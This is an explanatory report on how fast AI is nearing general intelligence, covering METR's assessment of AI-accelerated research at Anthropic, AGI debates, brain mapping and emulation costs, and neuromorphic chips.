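AI can accelerate research without being able to do it alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure this acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week investigation in which METR's staff saw confidential data and interviewed employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, mainly to people working with AI assistance.

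METR based this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

Employees using the company's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. People may overestimate their own gains, but this figure could be consistent with an overall doubling. If AI makes a share p of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is 1/((1 − p) + p/12), which is 2 when p is about 55%. On this simple model, even infinitely fast AI on the same 55% would raise the overall speed-up only to about 2.2. Further acceleration would have to come from automating the other 45%, which probably includes much of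 the judgement that agents still lack.

The doubling is open to dispute. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training compute answers only part of this objection, since a company can also spend more on staff and experiments. OpenAI's results don't suggest that its progress doubled. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's own capability index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, whereas Epoch's measure of the whole frontier had risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, though the two indexes use different benchmarks.

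The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the evidence for acceleration is much clearer when it includes Anthropic's unreleased models. "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress within 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers of the public version have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

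AI assistance very probably speeds up research at Anthropic, but the factor of two is less certain. The findings are also not a claim of general intelligence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes company co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

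### Has AGI already arrived?

Whether AGI has arrived, as Brockman and Huang claimed, depends partly on how it is defined. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, define AGI much as OpenAI's charter does, but require only that it match people at most economically valuable work. They separate this capability from its deployment and its effects on society, which could both come later. They also find that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. People with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often still disagree about how near AGI is.

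OpenAI's figures are strong evidence that its systems do not yet meet RAND's definition. The company knows AI research well and has strong reasons to automate it, yet its agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks. Human researchers also fail at some tasks, so a fair comparison would need their failure rate. But even after Naam's adjustment for bad requests and faulty tools, the agents are reliable for only about 15 minutes.

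The AGI claim looks premature by the standard of the well-educated adult, which requires every ability. A defender of the claim could reply that the systems are already better than most people at an enormous range of things, and that no human could pass every test in mathematics, chemistry and programming either. Infobae reports that in a survey at OpenAI, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. That shows how useful the systems have become, but they may still be unable to replace a human colleague.

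Marcus also rejects the claim. He thinks much of the recent progress came from combining language models with symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check code. Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who formerly led AI research at Meta, rejects the claim too. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026) quotes him calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data, and plan by predicting the results of their actions.

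Both critics, LeCun and Marcus, propose other kinds of engineered AI rather than brain emulation. If they are right, today's language models may fail to reach AGI, but the engineered route could still arrive first.

### Three abilities that may be missing

Lasting learning is the clearest gap. People learn on the job, while a language model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so it starts each new task with the same knowledge as before. Simply continuing to train it on new experience can damage what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage reflects this gap.

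Engineers work around this by giving models room for very long texts, letting them search stored documents, and having agents write notes for later use. Some of these methods work remarkably well. The adapter that gave Astra a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context during a long task. Good notes can evidently replace a lot of memory within one task, but they are a poorer replacement for the gradual improvement of someone who has done a job for a year, because much of what that person has learned is skill that is hard to write down.

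Companies also release new models every few months, trained partly on what earlier ones did. This lets the product line learn slowly from experience, although an individual assistant does not learn this way. No one knows whether better notes and frequent retraining will be enough. A single brain can keep learning for decades without losing most of what it knows, and this is the ability that brain-inspired ideas seem most likely to improve in AI.

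Engineered AI's difficulty learning from few examples looks less permanent than it did a year ago. Language models train on trillions of words, while a child learns to speak from perhaps tens of millions. LeCun offers one explanation in his talks. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. The total is about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. On this account, children learn from a similar amount of data, but theirs is richer, and text cannot replace it.

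The comparison is incomplete because blind children also learn to speak and reason, with far less sensory input. Evolution may have given the brain a better starting point, or the brain may have a more efficient learning rule. Either way, a model that needed enormous amounts of training data can learn quickly afterwards. ARC-AGI-3 was built to test this ability, and the best score rose steeply within six months without imitating the brain. Its puzzle games are much simpler than most new situations at work, so the result doesn't settle the matter, but ordinary engineering is making rapid progress here.

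Physical skill is the least developed of the three, and its importance depends on the definition of AGI. The tests of Hendrycks and colleagues don't include movement, while Sarma and colleagues note that some forecasting questions about AGI require robotics. Robots have no training data comparable in scale to the internet's text, because few recordings exist of what a hand feels and does during tasks such as folding a shirt. Still, in April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence reported that a robot controlled by its model π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in the model's training data, though it still made mistakes.

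Copying a brain would not remove this difficulty. An emulated carpenter would remember how to use a chisel, but her brain would send signals to muscles she no longer had. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that engineers would have to translate brain activity into movement, and sights, sounds and bodily signals into a form the model could use. Most emulation work does not yet routinely include a simulated body. A robot controlled by an emulation would also need good hands and sensors, and the companies building engineered AI have more reason to pay for them.

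### Money and people

The engineered route has far more resources. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, 2026). Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly toward brain emulation, and that the total was probably under 5,000 including people in overlapping parts of neuroscience, hardware and software.

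The two figures measure different things, but assuming a cost per person makes them comparable. If each of the 5,000 people cost $400,000 a year, including equipment, the total would be $2 billion a year, about what the four companies planned to spend every day. Much of the companies' money goes on data centres that also run ordinary cloud services, so only part of it pays for progress towards AGI. Their figure also leaves out most salaries and everything spent by other companies and governments, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

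More money would help some areas more than others. Emulation researchers can use the same graphics processors as AI companies, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that a single one can already simulate an insect-scale nervous system. But they lack data about real brains, which more data centres can't supply. A large increase in funding could buy more microscopes and staff, but training people and developing the methods would take years.

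The gap is also likely to last, because engineered AI earns money long before it reaches general intelligence. A model that can do half of a programmer's tasks is a valuable product. An emulation of half a mouse brain might be valuable to scientists and drug companies, but few others would pay for it. Emulation therefore needs patient funders for most of its development, while revenue from each improvement in engineered AI helps fund the next.

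## How close are scientists to emulating a human brain?

Nobody has yet emulated a whole brain, not even that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Scientists can completely map the wiring of small brains and use supercomputers to run simplified models with as many neurons as a human brain. They mainly lack data on how living neurons behave and how their connections change with experience.

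Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, lists what any emulation would need as a minimum:

- a wiring diagram
- a model of some non-neuronal cells, and of hormones and other chemicals that alter how neurons behave
- accurate neural activity
- plasticity, meaning the changes in connections through which a brain learns

No existing model has all four. Schons expects many of his readers to live to see a human brain emulation, though even his optimistic estimate is the late 2040s.

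### Recording a living brain

Researchers need recordings of living brains to set the unknown values in a model neuron, such as how quickly it recovers after firing, by adjusting them until the model matches the recordings. They also need recordings they did not use for fitting, to check whether the finished model behaves like the animal.

The ideal recording would capture every electrical pulse, or spike, from every neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues call a recording "whole-brain" if it covers at least 90% of the neurons. As of September 2025, nobody had made a whole-brain recording at single-spike resolution in any animal. The table gives their figures for recording and wiring.

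| Animal | Neurons | Most neurons recorded at once | Wiring mapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | About half | About ten individuals |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | About 80%, roughly once a second | Whole brain imaged, but proofreading unfinished |
| Adult fruit fly | 140,000 | Tens of thousands | One female brain, and one male brain with its nerve cord |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 1 million | A cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly not proofread |
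| Human | 86 billion | About 100 with one probe | A cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 neurons proofread |

Most of the larger recordings come from calcium imaging. Researchers engineer an animal's neurons to make a protein that glows when the neuron fires and calcium enters the cell, then film the glow through a microscope. The signal is slow, so it often blurs several spikes together. In zebrafish, calcium imaging is still about a hundred times too slow for the fastest neurons. Voltage imaging, a newer method, detects the electrical change directly. One team used it to film between a quarter and a third of a larval zebrafish's neurons 200 times a second, but has published data from only one fish. Electrodes can record every spike, but they sample few neurons and damage the tissue they pass through.

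Critics of emulation often ask why, if the idea is sound, nobody has emulated a worm. Schons replies that small animals can be surprisingly hard to record. A crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. Fruit flies have air-filled tubes in their brains that scatter light. This is a fair answer, but it also suggests that success in one species may not transfer easily to the next, since each seems to need its own methods.

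A more basic problem with larger brains is that their tissue scatters so much light that microscopes can make out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres of a mouse's brain. According to Schons, the best optical methods record about a million cells 20 times a second, or 20 million readings per second. Recording every human neuron 200 times a second would produce 17.2 trillion readings per second, about 860,000 times as many. Neither Schons nor Zanichelli and colleagues expect anyone to record a whole mammal's brain this way in the foreseeable future.

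Their alternative is to learn, in small animals, how to predict a neuron's activity from its shape, connections and molecules, and then apply the same rules to scans of larger brains. There is some evidence that this can work. Researchers measured the strength of synapses in mouse cortex, examined the same synapses under an electron microscope, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. But when researchers activated individual neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how other neurons responded, covering 23,433 pairs, the signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring. This happened because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with.

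### Mapping the wiring

To map a connectome, technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from one slice to the next. Finally, people look for places where the software has broken one neuron into pieces or joined two together.

Researchers took 15 years to produce the first worm connectome, tracing neurons by hand with coloured pens on printed photographs. Schons puts its cost at about $16,500 per neuron, compared with about $100 in recent projects on small animals. At $100 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion. To produce one for $1 billion, scientists would have to cut the cost to about one cent per neuron.

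The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen about 165-fold in nearly 40 years, and it has to fall another 10,000-fold. The required drop is probably even greater, because mammals' neurons are larger and have more branches. Proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron.

Proofreading is the largest expense in mapping a connectome. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that for a mouse, imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading $7–21 billion. Lowering the cost therefore depends largely on automating proofreading, and there has been progress in three areas.

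The first is better tracing software. Google Research trained a system called PATHFINDER on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, so it could learn what real neurons look like. PATHFINDER scores whether joining two fragments would produce a plausible neuron, and rejects the join if not. Schons reports that this cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. If costs fell by the same factor, the Wellcome Trust's estimate for proofreading a mouse brain would drop to between $90 million and $260 million.

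Protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 different proteins into a mouse's brain, and each neuron makes its own combination of them. After the mouse dies, researchers stain the proteins with fluorescent antibodies. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2^18, or 262,144, possible combinations. That is far fewer than a mouse's 70 million neurons, but tracing software mostly has to distinguish a neuron from its neighbours. In a small volume of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate with the barcodes as with a single colour, and the barcodes let the software match pieces of a neuron across gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

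Barcodes would be harder to use on people. The neurons have to be alive to make the proteins, so someone would need gene therapy throughout their brain before they died. A human project would probably rely more on tracing software.

The third advance is expansion microscopy, which enlarges tissue so that light microscopes can resolve finer details. These microscopes normally cannot resolve anything much smaller than 200 nanometres, and many of the structures that matter are 10 or 20 times smaller. Researchers infuse the tissue with a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, then add water to make it swell. If the tissue swells to 20 times its original width, details 10 nanometres apart end up 200 nanometres apart, far enough for an ordinary light microscope to distinguish them. Researchers can also stain particular proteins, such as the receptors at a synapse, which electron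 microscopes barely show.

LICONN, a version of expansion microscopy, enlarges tissue about 16-fold. Its developers imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, in enough detail to trace every neuron. A human brain occupies about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so one microscope working at that speed would need about 890,000 years. A faster design, ExA-SPIM, collects image data 56 times as quickly, which would cut this to about 16,000 years, or one year with 16,000 microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues put the price of each microscope at $175,000 to $250,000, so 16,000 would cost $3–4 billion. However, ExA-SPIM's resolution is about ten times too coarse, and nobody has combined its speed with LICONN's detail.

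Schons now thinks a first mouse connectome could cost between $100 million and a few hundred million dollars, assuming software takes over nearly all the proofreading. Because a human brain has over 1,000 times as many neurons, he extrapolates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion. That is a little over $1 per neuron, but still about 100 times the billion-dollar budget. The companies building engineered AI could afford it, but they have little reason to buy it.

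Storage would be expensive too. Images of a human brain at 10-nanometre resolution would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or 2 billion one-terabyte drives. One compression method shrinks such images by a factor of up to 128 without harming the later tracing, which could cut the total to about 16 million drives.

### Is a dead brain enough?

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap relied mainly on scanning dead tissue, as Zanichelli and colleagues still do. If Eth is right that emulation also requires nanoscale probes in living brains, it is much further away.

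Expansion microscopy has weakened Eth's argument, because it can reveal much of the chemistry that he thought could not be seen in a dead brain. Researchers have now stained more than 20 proteins in a single piece of mouse brain. They may need to stain many more, since even the worm has over 300 neuropeptides (small signalling molecules) and about 150 receptors for them. But staining more proteins is a more routine problem than inventing a probe that can work inside trillions of living synapses.

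Still, a scan of a dead brain captures only one moment. It can show that a synapse is large, but not how that synapse would change if the two neurons fired together a hundred times. To learn the rules for how synapses change, researchers have to study living cells. They could use animals, neurons grown in a dish, or tissue that surgeons remove from patients, without putting probes throughout the brain they want to copy. The rules are probably similar from person to person, while the wiring differs much more.

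An emulation of a particular person would also need that person's memories. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until their brains show almost no electrical activity, and the patients usually still have their memories when they wake up. Long-term memories therefore seem to depend on lasting physical structure, which a good enough scan might capture, although nobody has yet read a complex memory from a preserved brain. Still, Eth's living probes look unnecessary for emulating a generic human brain, and possibly for emulating an individual one.

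### Turning a map into a model

After mapping a brain, researchers have to turn each neuron into equations. One of the simplest models is called leaky integrate-and-fire. The neuron's voltage *V* follows

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

where *I* is the current arriving from other neurons, *R* is the resistance of the cell's membrane, V_rest is the voltage at rest, and τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to it. When *V* reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires and its voltage resets. A Hodgkin–Huxley model adds equations for the ion channels that produce the spike. A multi-compartment model goes further and divides the cell into sections, each with its own voltage.

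More detailed models can reproduce more of what neurons do, but they have more unknown parameters. Different parameter values can produce the same activity, so a model can match every recording and still get the mechanism wrong. It may fail in situations that nobody recorded. Researchers can reduce this problem by switching individual neurons on or off in both the animal and the model, then checking whether the two respond the same way.

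Researchers can also train an artificial neural network to predict brain activity directly, without modeling the biology. One team trained networks on recordings from 284 worms, and they could predict roughly the next 20 seconds of activity. The error fell steadily as the team added data. If that trend continued, predicting about two minutes would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Even then, the network would be closer to the diary-trained language model than to an emulation, because it would imitate the activity without reproducing its causes.

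### The worm, the fly and the giant simulations

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, is the best-known attempt to simulate *C. elegans*. Its virtual worm can crawl, but signals pass only from the nervous system to the body, so the nervous system does not respond to what the body touches. BAAIWorm, which appeared in 2024, also sends signals back to the nervous system. It models 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, with 14 types of ion channel, and connects them to a soft body with 96 muscles. The virtual worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does.

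BAAIWorm leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons, and its connections do not change, so it cannot learn. It also omits neuropeptides, as does every other worm simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed. Its developers checked their model neurons against electrical recordings from only five real ones and inferred the settings of the rest from similar types. BAAIWorm models one behaviour well, but real worms also sleep, search for mates and learn to avoid smells they associate with illness.

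The most impressive result so far is a model of the fruit fly brain, built in 2024 by a team at the University of California, Berkeley. It uses the wiring of more than 127,400 of the fly's roughly 140,000 brain neurons, with over 50 million synapses. (The lead author, Philip Shiu, also co-wrote the emulation report.) Every neuron was a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. The team took most of the model's parameters from earlier experiments and fitted only one, the strength of a single synapse's effect on the next neuron. They chose its value so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart fire at about 80% of its maximum rate.

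They then used the model to predict which neurons would take part in feeding and in cleaning the antennae, and compared the predictions with experiments on real flies in which researchers recorded neurons, silenced them or switched them on with light. The model was right in 91% of 164 cases. Because the model had only one fitted parameter, this is strong evidence that wiring determines much of what these circuits do.

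The fly model's results on feeding and grooming are weaker evidence about the rest of the brain. Both behaviors are fairly direct responses to a taste or a touch, and biologists already understood the two circuits well. The model's neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. The team treated dopamine and serotonin as if they simply excited the next neuron, although their main role is to change how circuits behave. The team also left out gap junctions, which are direct electrical connections between cells, because the brain map did not include them. The model also has no body and cannot learn.

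Simulations of the human brain are far larger, but we learn less from them about emulation. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, taking about ten hours to compute five minutes of brain activity. The team inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, but MRI is far too coarse to show individual neurons, let alone their connections. The model neurons averaged about 600 synapses each, which Schons estimates is five to ten times too few.

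The Fudan model is a useful test of computing. It shows that a supercomputer can update 86 billion simple neurons and pass signals between them, and that most of the delay comes from moving data between processors. But it does not show that the simulated brain thinks. Simulating the same number of neurons with random wiring on the same machine would need just as much power.

### A brain that cannot learn

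Almost all of these models leave out lasting plasticity. That is a serious omission for building a mind, though it is a reasonable simplification for studying a reflex, because a fly's feeding circuit changes little in half a second.

If researchers copied an adult's brain perfectly but froze every synapse at the strength it had when scanned, the emulation might understand a question and begin a sensible answer, since brief patterns of activity can hold a thought for a few seconds. It could use old memories but would form no new ones, so a few minutes into a meeting, it would have forgotten how the meeting began. People with severe amnesia have a similar problem, but most can still learn new physical skills, which the emulation could not.

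A frozen emulation could not store new long-term memories, a weakness it would share with today's language models. Under the AGI standard of Hendrycks and colleagues, it would score zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-5 did, so it would not qualify as an AGI even though it started as a copy of an educated adult.

Schons expects the first emulations to be generic brains. Plasticity matters even more for these, because someone would have to educate them. If their learning rules were wrong, they might never learn to speak.

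The rules governing how connections between neurons change are hard to discover because the changes happen over very different timescales. A synapse can become stronger or weaker for a fraction of a second after a burst of spikes. Other changes last for hours or days, and over weeks, neurons grow new synapses and remove old ones. A common model of the lasting changes is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse strengthens if the first neuron fires shortly before the second and weakens if the order is reversed. This model fits some laboratory experiments, but the simple version fails when neurons fire in rapid bursts, and it leaves out the effects of sleep, stress and hormones on memory.

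Researchers cannot use the best microscopes to watch synapses change as an animal learns, because these microscopes destroy the tissue they image. They can compare a mouse that has learned a task with one that has not, but the two mice had different wiring to begin with. They can also follow a small number of synapses in a living animal, but in less detail.

Small errors in an emulation's rules could be difficult to notice. The emulation might behave normally in a ten-minute test, then deteriorate over a month as its synapses slowly became too strong or too weak. Its builders would have to run it for a month to find out. This is one reason to doubt that emulation will quickly follow a complete map of the brain.

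### Putting the brain in a body

A brain needs something to sense and something to control, so researchers test brain models in simulated bodies. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two virtual flies with more than 60 body segments each. One, NeuroMechFly, can walk, groom itself and follow a scent around obstacles. The other can also fly and turn rapidly in the air.

Both simulated flies move realistically, but neither has a model of a fly's whole brain. A conventional artificial network, trained to imitate recordings of real flies, controls the flying one. NeuroMechFly has been connected to a model of the fly's visual system based on real wiring, which helped it follow another fly. Realistic movement is poor evidence of emulation, because engineers can train a network to produce it without copying a brain.

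In 2026, the company Eon Systems claimed that it had emulated a fly. Other researchers had already published the Berkeley brain model and the virtual bodies. Joining a connectome-based brain to a body would be a real advance, since the brain's actions could then affect what it senses next. But a fly made from those parts would still be a partial model of a fly's brain, however lifelike it looked on video, because it would lack plasticity and realistic chemical signalling, two of the four things on Schons's list.

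A better test would be whether the virtual fly can learn. Real flies learn to avoid a smell that has been paired with an electric shock. An emulated fly should do the same by changing the same synapses, and it should fail to learn if researchers silence the neurons that real flies need for the task. It should also pass tests that its builders did not use to fit the model.

Researchers have begun to agree on some tests of brain emulation, but none is enough on its own. In ZAPBench, a model must use ten seconds of activity from about 70,000 zebrafish neurons to predict the next 30 seconds. A model can do this accurately without working like a brain. The "embodied Turing test", which a group of neuroscientists proposed in 2023, compares a virtual animal's behavior with a real one's and has the same weakness. A convincing claim of emulation would need both kinds of test, along with experiments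 that interfere with particular neurons.

The simulated body may not have to be very accurate. People adapt to losing a limb or receiving a cochlear implant and remain themselves, and an emulation with working plasticity could probably adapt to a simplified body too. A copy of a particular person might need a more accurate one, because hormones and other signals from the body affect mood and motivation. To qualify as AGI, an emulation would only need to think and work normally.

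### What would it cost to run?

The estimates below are for what it would cost to run a working model of a human brain if researchers solved all of these problems. They are one author's rough calculations, made partly with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Several of the inputs are guesses, so the results could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The calculation assumes 86 billion neurons, each with five compartments, and 170 trillion synapses whose strength varies with recent activity. The computer updates everything 10,000 times per second of brain time. Each neuron then needs about 3.45 million arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) and each synapse about 80,000:

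- Neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s
- Synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8 × 10^4 ≈ 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98% of it. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s on this kind of work, so the model would need about 209,000 of them. This estimate excludes lasting plasticity, which might double the computation needed.

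Most of that work would be wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only a few times a second and nothing happens at a given synapse in nearly all of the 10,000 updates. The computer could instead update a synapse only when a spike arrives, calculating in one step how it has changed since the last spike. That takes about 100 operations per spike. If neurons fire once a second on average, the computation required for the synapses falls from 1.4 × 10^19 to 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The neurons still require 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so the total falls about 44-fold. Sending spikes between thousands of chips would offset some of this reduction, and the author assumes a reduction of between 10-fold and 50-fold.

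After that, the main limit is memory. The computer has to keep the state of every synapse, including the silent ones, in fast memory. The author estimates that this would take between 1 and 3.5 petabytes if the emulation includes plasticity. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one emulation would need roughly 10,000 to 40,000 of them. The lower figure assumes that engineers could delete most of the weakest synapses without harming the mind, which nobody has tested.

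At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. The author thinks the emulation could run at up to five times human speed. At that speed, each hour of thought would cost $8,000, while a senior professional might charge $200 an hour. Newer chips hold more memory, up to 288 gigabytes for Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, so about 3,500 to 12,000 would be enough, although each costs more to rent.

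Schons also estimates that a human brain would need about 20,000 processors, but he assumes the simplest kind of model neuron, so the two estimates agree less closely than they seem to. Both suggest that hardware is not the main obstacle. The Fudan team had 14,000 processors in 2024, and AI companies have far more. If a working model existed today, one of those companies could probably afford to run it, but not to run enough copies to replace many of its employees.

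Matching what a brain can do may take much less computing power than simulating how it does it. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He was very uncertain, and gave up to a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s. The 10^15 figure is about 1/14,000 of the 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s for the detailed model, and 15 H100s could supply it even at the slower rate used above.

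The two numbers are compatible because Carlsmith's covers any software that can do the same tasks as a brain, whereas an emulation has to compute ion channels and synapses even if less computation could produce the same thought. Until engineers learned which details they could leave out, an emulation would probably be an expensive way to obtain human-level work.

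## How far have neuromorphic chips and brain-inspired algorithms come?

Engineers can copy features of the brain without scanning one. Some design chips that work more like neurons, mainly to save energy. Others try to work out how the brain learns and write software that learns similarly. The largest neuromorphic machines now have more than a billion artificial neurons, and several brain-inspired AI models have attracted attention since 2025. So far, the clearest gains have been in energy and speed. There is much less evidence that copying the brain makes a machine more intelligent.

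### How a neuromorphic chip saves energy

Neuromorphic chips are usually event-driven, meaning that a unit does work only when a spike reaches it. They also keep memory next to the circuits that compute, so data travels a shorter distance.

Suppose 1,000 neurons each connect to 1,000 others. A conventional processor multiplies each input by the weight of each of its connections, which takes 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million multiplications, and adds up the results. In a spiking network, if only 20 of the neurons fire at a given moment, a neuromorphic chip processes only their 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 connections. Because a spike is either present or absent, the chip can add the weights of those connections without multiplying.

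The saving shrinks because a single spike carries little information. A spiking network might need ten time steps to pass on what an ordinary network conveys in one number. If 20 neurons fire at each step, the ten steps require 200,000 additions. If half the neurons fire, they require 5 million, and the chip might use more energy than the conventional processor. Event-driven computing therefore saves energy only if most neurons are silent most of the time, as they are in the brain.

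Keeping memory close to the computing circuits also saves energy, because moving a number across a computer often takes more energy than calculating with it. A graphics processor keeps most of a large model in separate memory chips and streams the weights in as needed. But the fast memory that fits beside computing circuits is bulky, so holding a large model in it takes many chips. In *More than MACs*, a review from Argonne National Laboratory, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) explains that each bit takes six transistors and that these memory cells have barely shrunk in recent generations of chips.

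### The largest machines

Two of the largest neuromorphic systems are Intel's Hala Point and Zhejiang University's Darwin Monkey. Hala Point, which went to Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico in 2024, has 1,152 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. Darwin Monkey has 960 Darwin 3 chips, according to insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025). The table adds power and synapse figures for Hala Point from Data Center Dynamics and estimates for the brain from Olin-Ammentorp.

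| System | Neurons | Synapses | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Up to 2,600 watts |
| Darwin Monkey | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 2,000 watts |
| Human brain | 86 billion | 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion | About 20 watts |

Intel compares Hala Point's neuron count with an owl's, and Zhejiang University compares Darwin Monkey's with a macaque's. The machines look much smaller when measured by synapses. Hala Point has about 110 per neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50, compared with more than 1,000 in the human brain. Matching the human brain's synapse count, even at the low estimate of 100 trillion, would take nearly 800 Hala Points, which could draw 2 megawatts. But they might run faster than a brain. *Intel Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic System to Enable More Sustainable AI*, a reprint of the company's announcement, puts Hala Point's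 speed at 20 times the brain's when all its neurons are in use, though Intel did not intend the machine to model brains.

The tasks these machines have run are less impressive than their size. Zhejiang University has used Darwin Monkey to run a brain-inspired language model based on DeepSeek and to simulate worm, zebrafish, mouse and macaque brains at various scales. The university's announcement gives no test scores for the language model. As with the Fudan simulation, the fact that a model has about as many neurons as an animal does not show that it behaves like that animal.

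Hala Point is mainly a research tool. Sandia National Laboratories' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* reports that smaller neuromorphic systems had beaten conventional computers on speed, accuracy and energy in several laboratories. Loihi systems do useful but narrow jobs. Intel claims that they can solve some optimisation problems with a hundredth of the energy conventional computers use, and Ericsson has applied Loihi 2 to running telecom networks.

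Other designs copy less from the brain. IBM's NorthPole keeps memory beside its computing circuits but runs conventional, non-spiking networks. SpiNNaker2 uses many small programmable processors, so researchers can run spiking networks, conventional ones or a mixture.

### Why graphics processors keep their lead

The main problem with spiking networks is that they are hard to train. To train a conventional network, software calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. This works badly for a neuron that either fires or doesn't. If the neuron fires at a voltage of 1 and its voltage is 0.80, a small change in a weight might raise it to 0.81, and the neuron still wouldn't fire. The error stays the same, so the calculation doesn't show whether the change was in the right direction.

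Researchers often solve this with a "surrogate gradient". When they calculate the adjustments, they treat the neuron's output as rising smoothly near the threshold instead of jumping from 0 to 1. This approximation is good enough to train many networks, but its errors can build up over many layers and time steps.

Spiking networks are also hard to train in parallel, because a neuron's voltage depends on its voltage a moment earlier and the computer has to work through the steps in order. A transformer can process all the words of a training text at once, which suits a graphics processor with thousands of circuits working in parallel. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) adds that the standard neuron models can make training unstable, and that with a fixed firing threshold many neurons fall silent or fire too much.

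Graphics processors are also more efficient than comparing their power use with the brain's 20 watts suggests. People speak at about 200 words a minute, so Olin-Ammentorp calculates that a brain uses about 6 joules per word (20 watts × 60 seconds ÷ 200). The 12 language models in his comparison, running on Nvidia chips, use less. The comparison leaves out the energy needed to train the models, and a brain also keeps a body alive while a person talks. But it shows that a brain's low power consumption doesn't necessarily mean it uses less energy per unit of work.

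Language models save energy by serving many people at once, which engineers call batching. The energy per word is roughly (mb + k)/b, where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the energy needed to fetch the model's weights from memory, and m is the extra energy each request uses. If k is 100 units and m is 1, a word takes 101 units for a single user but only 2 when 100 users share the batch. A robot that has to react immediately can't wait for 99 other requests, so neuromorphic chips have the advantage there because they can be efficient without batching. Chatbot companies have less need for these chips because they have millions of users.

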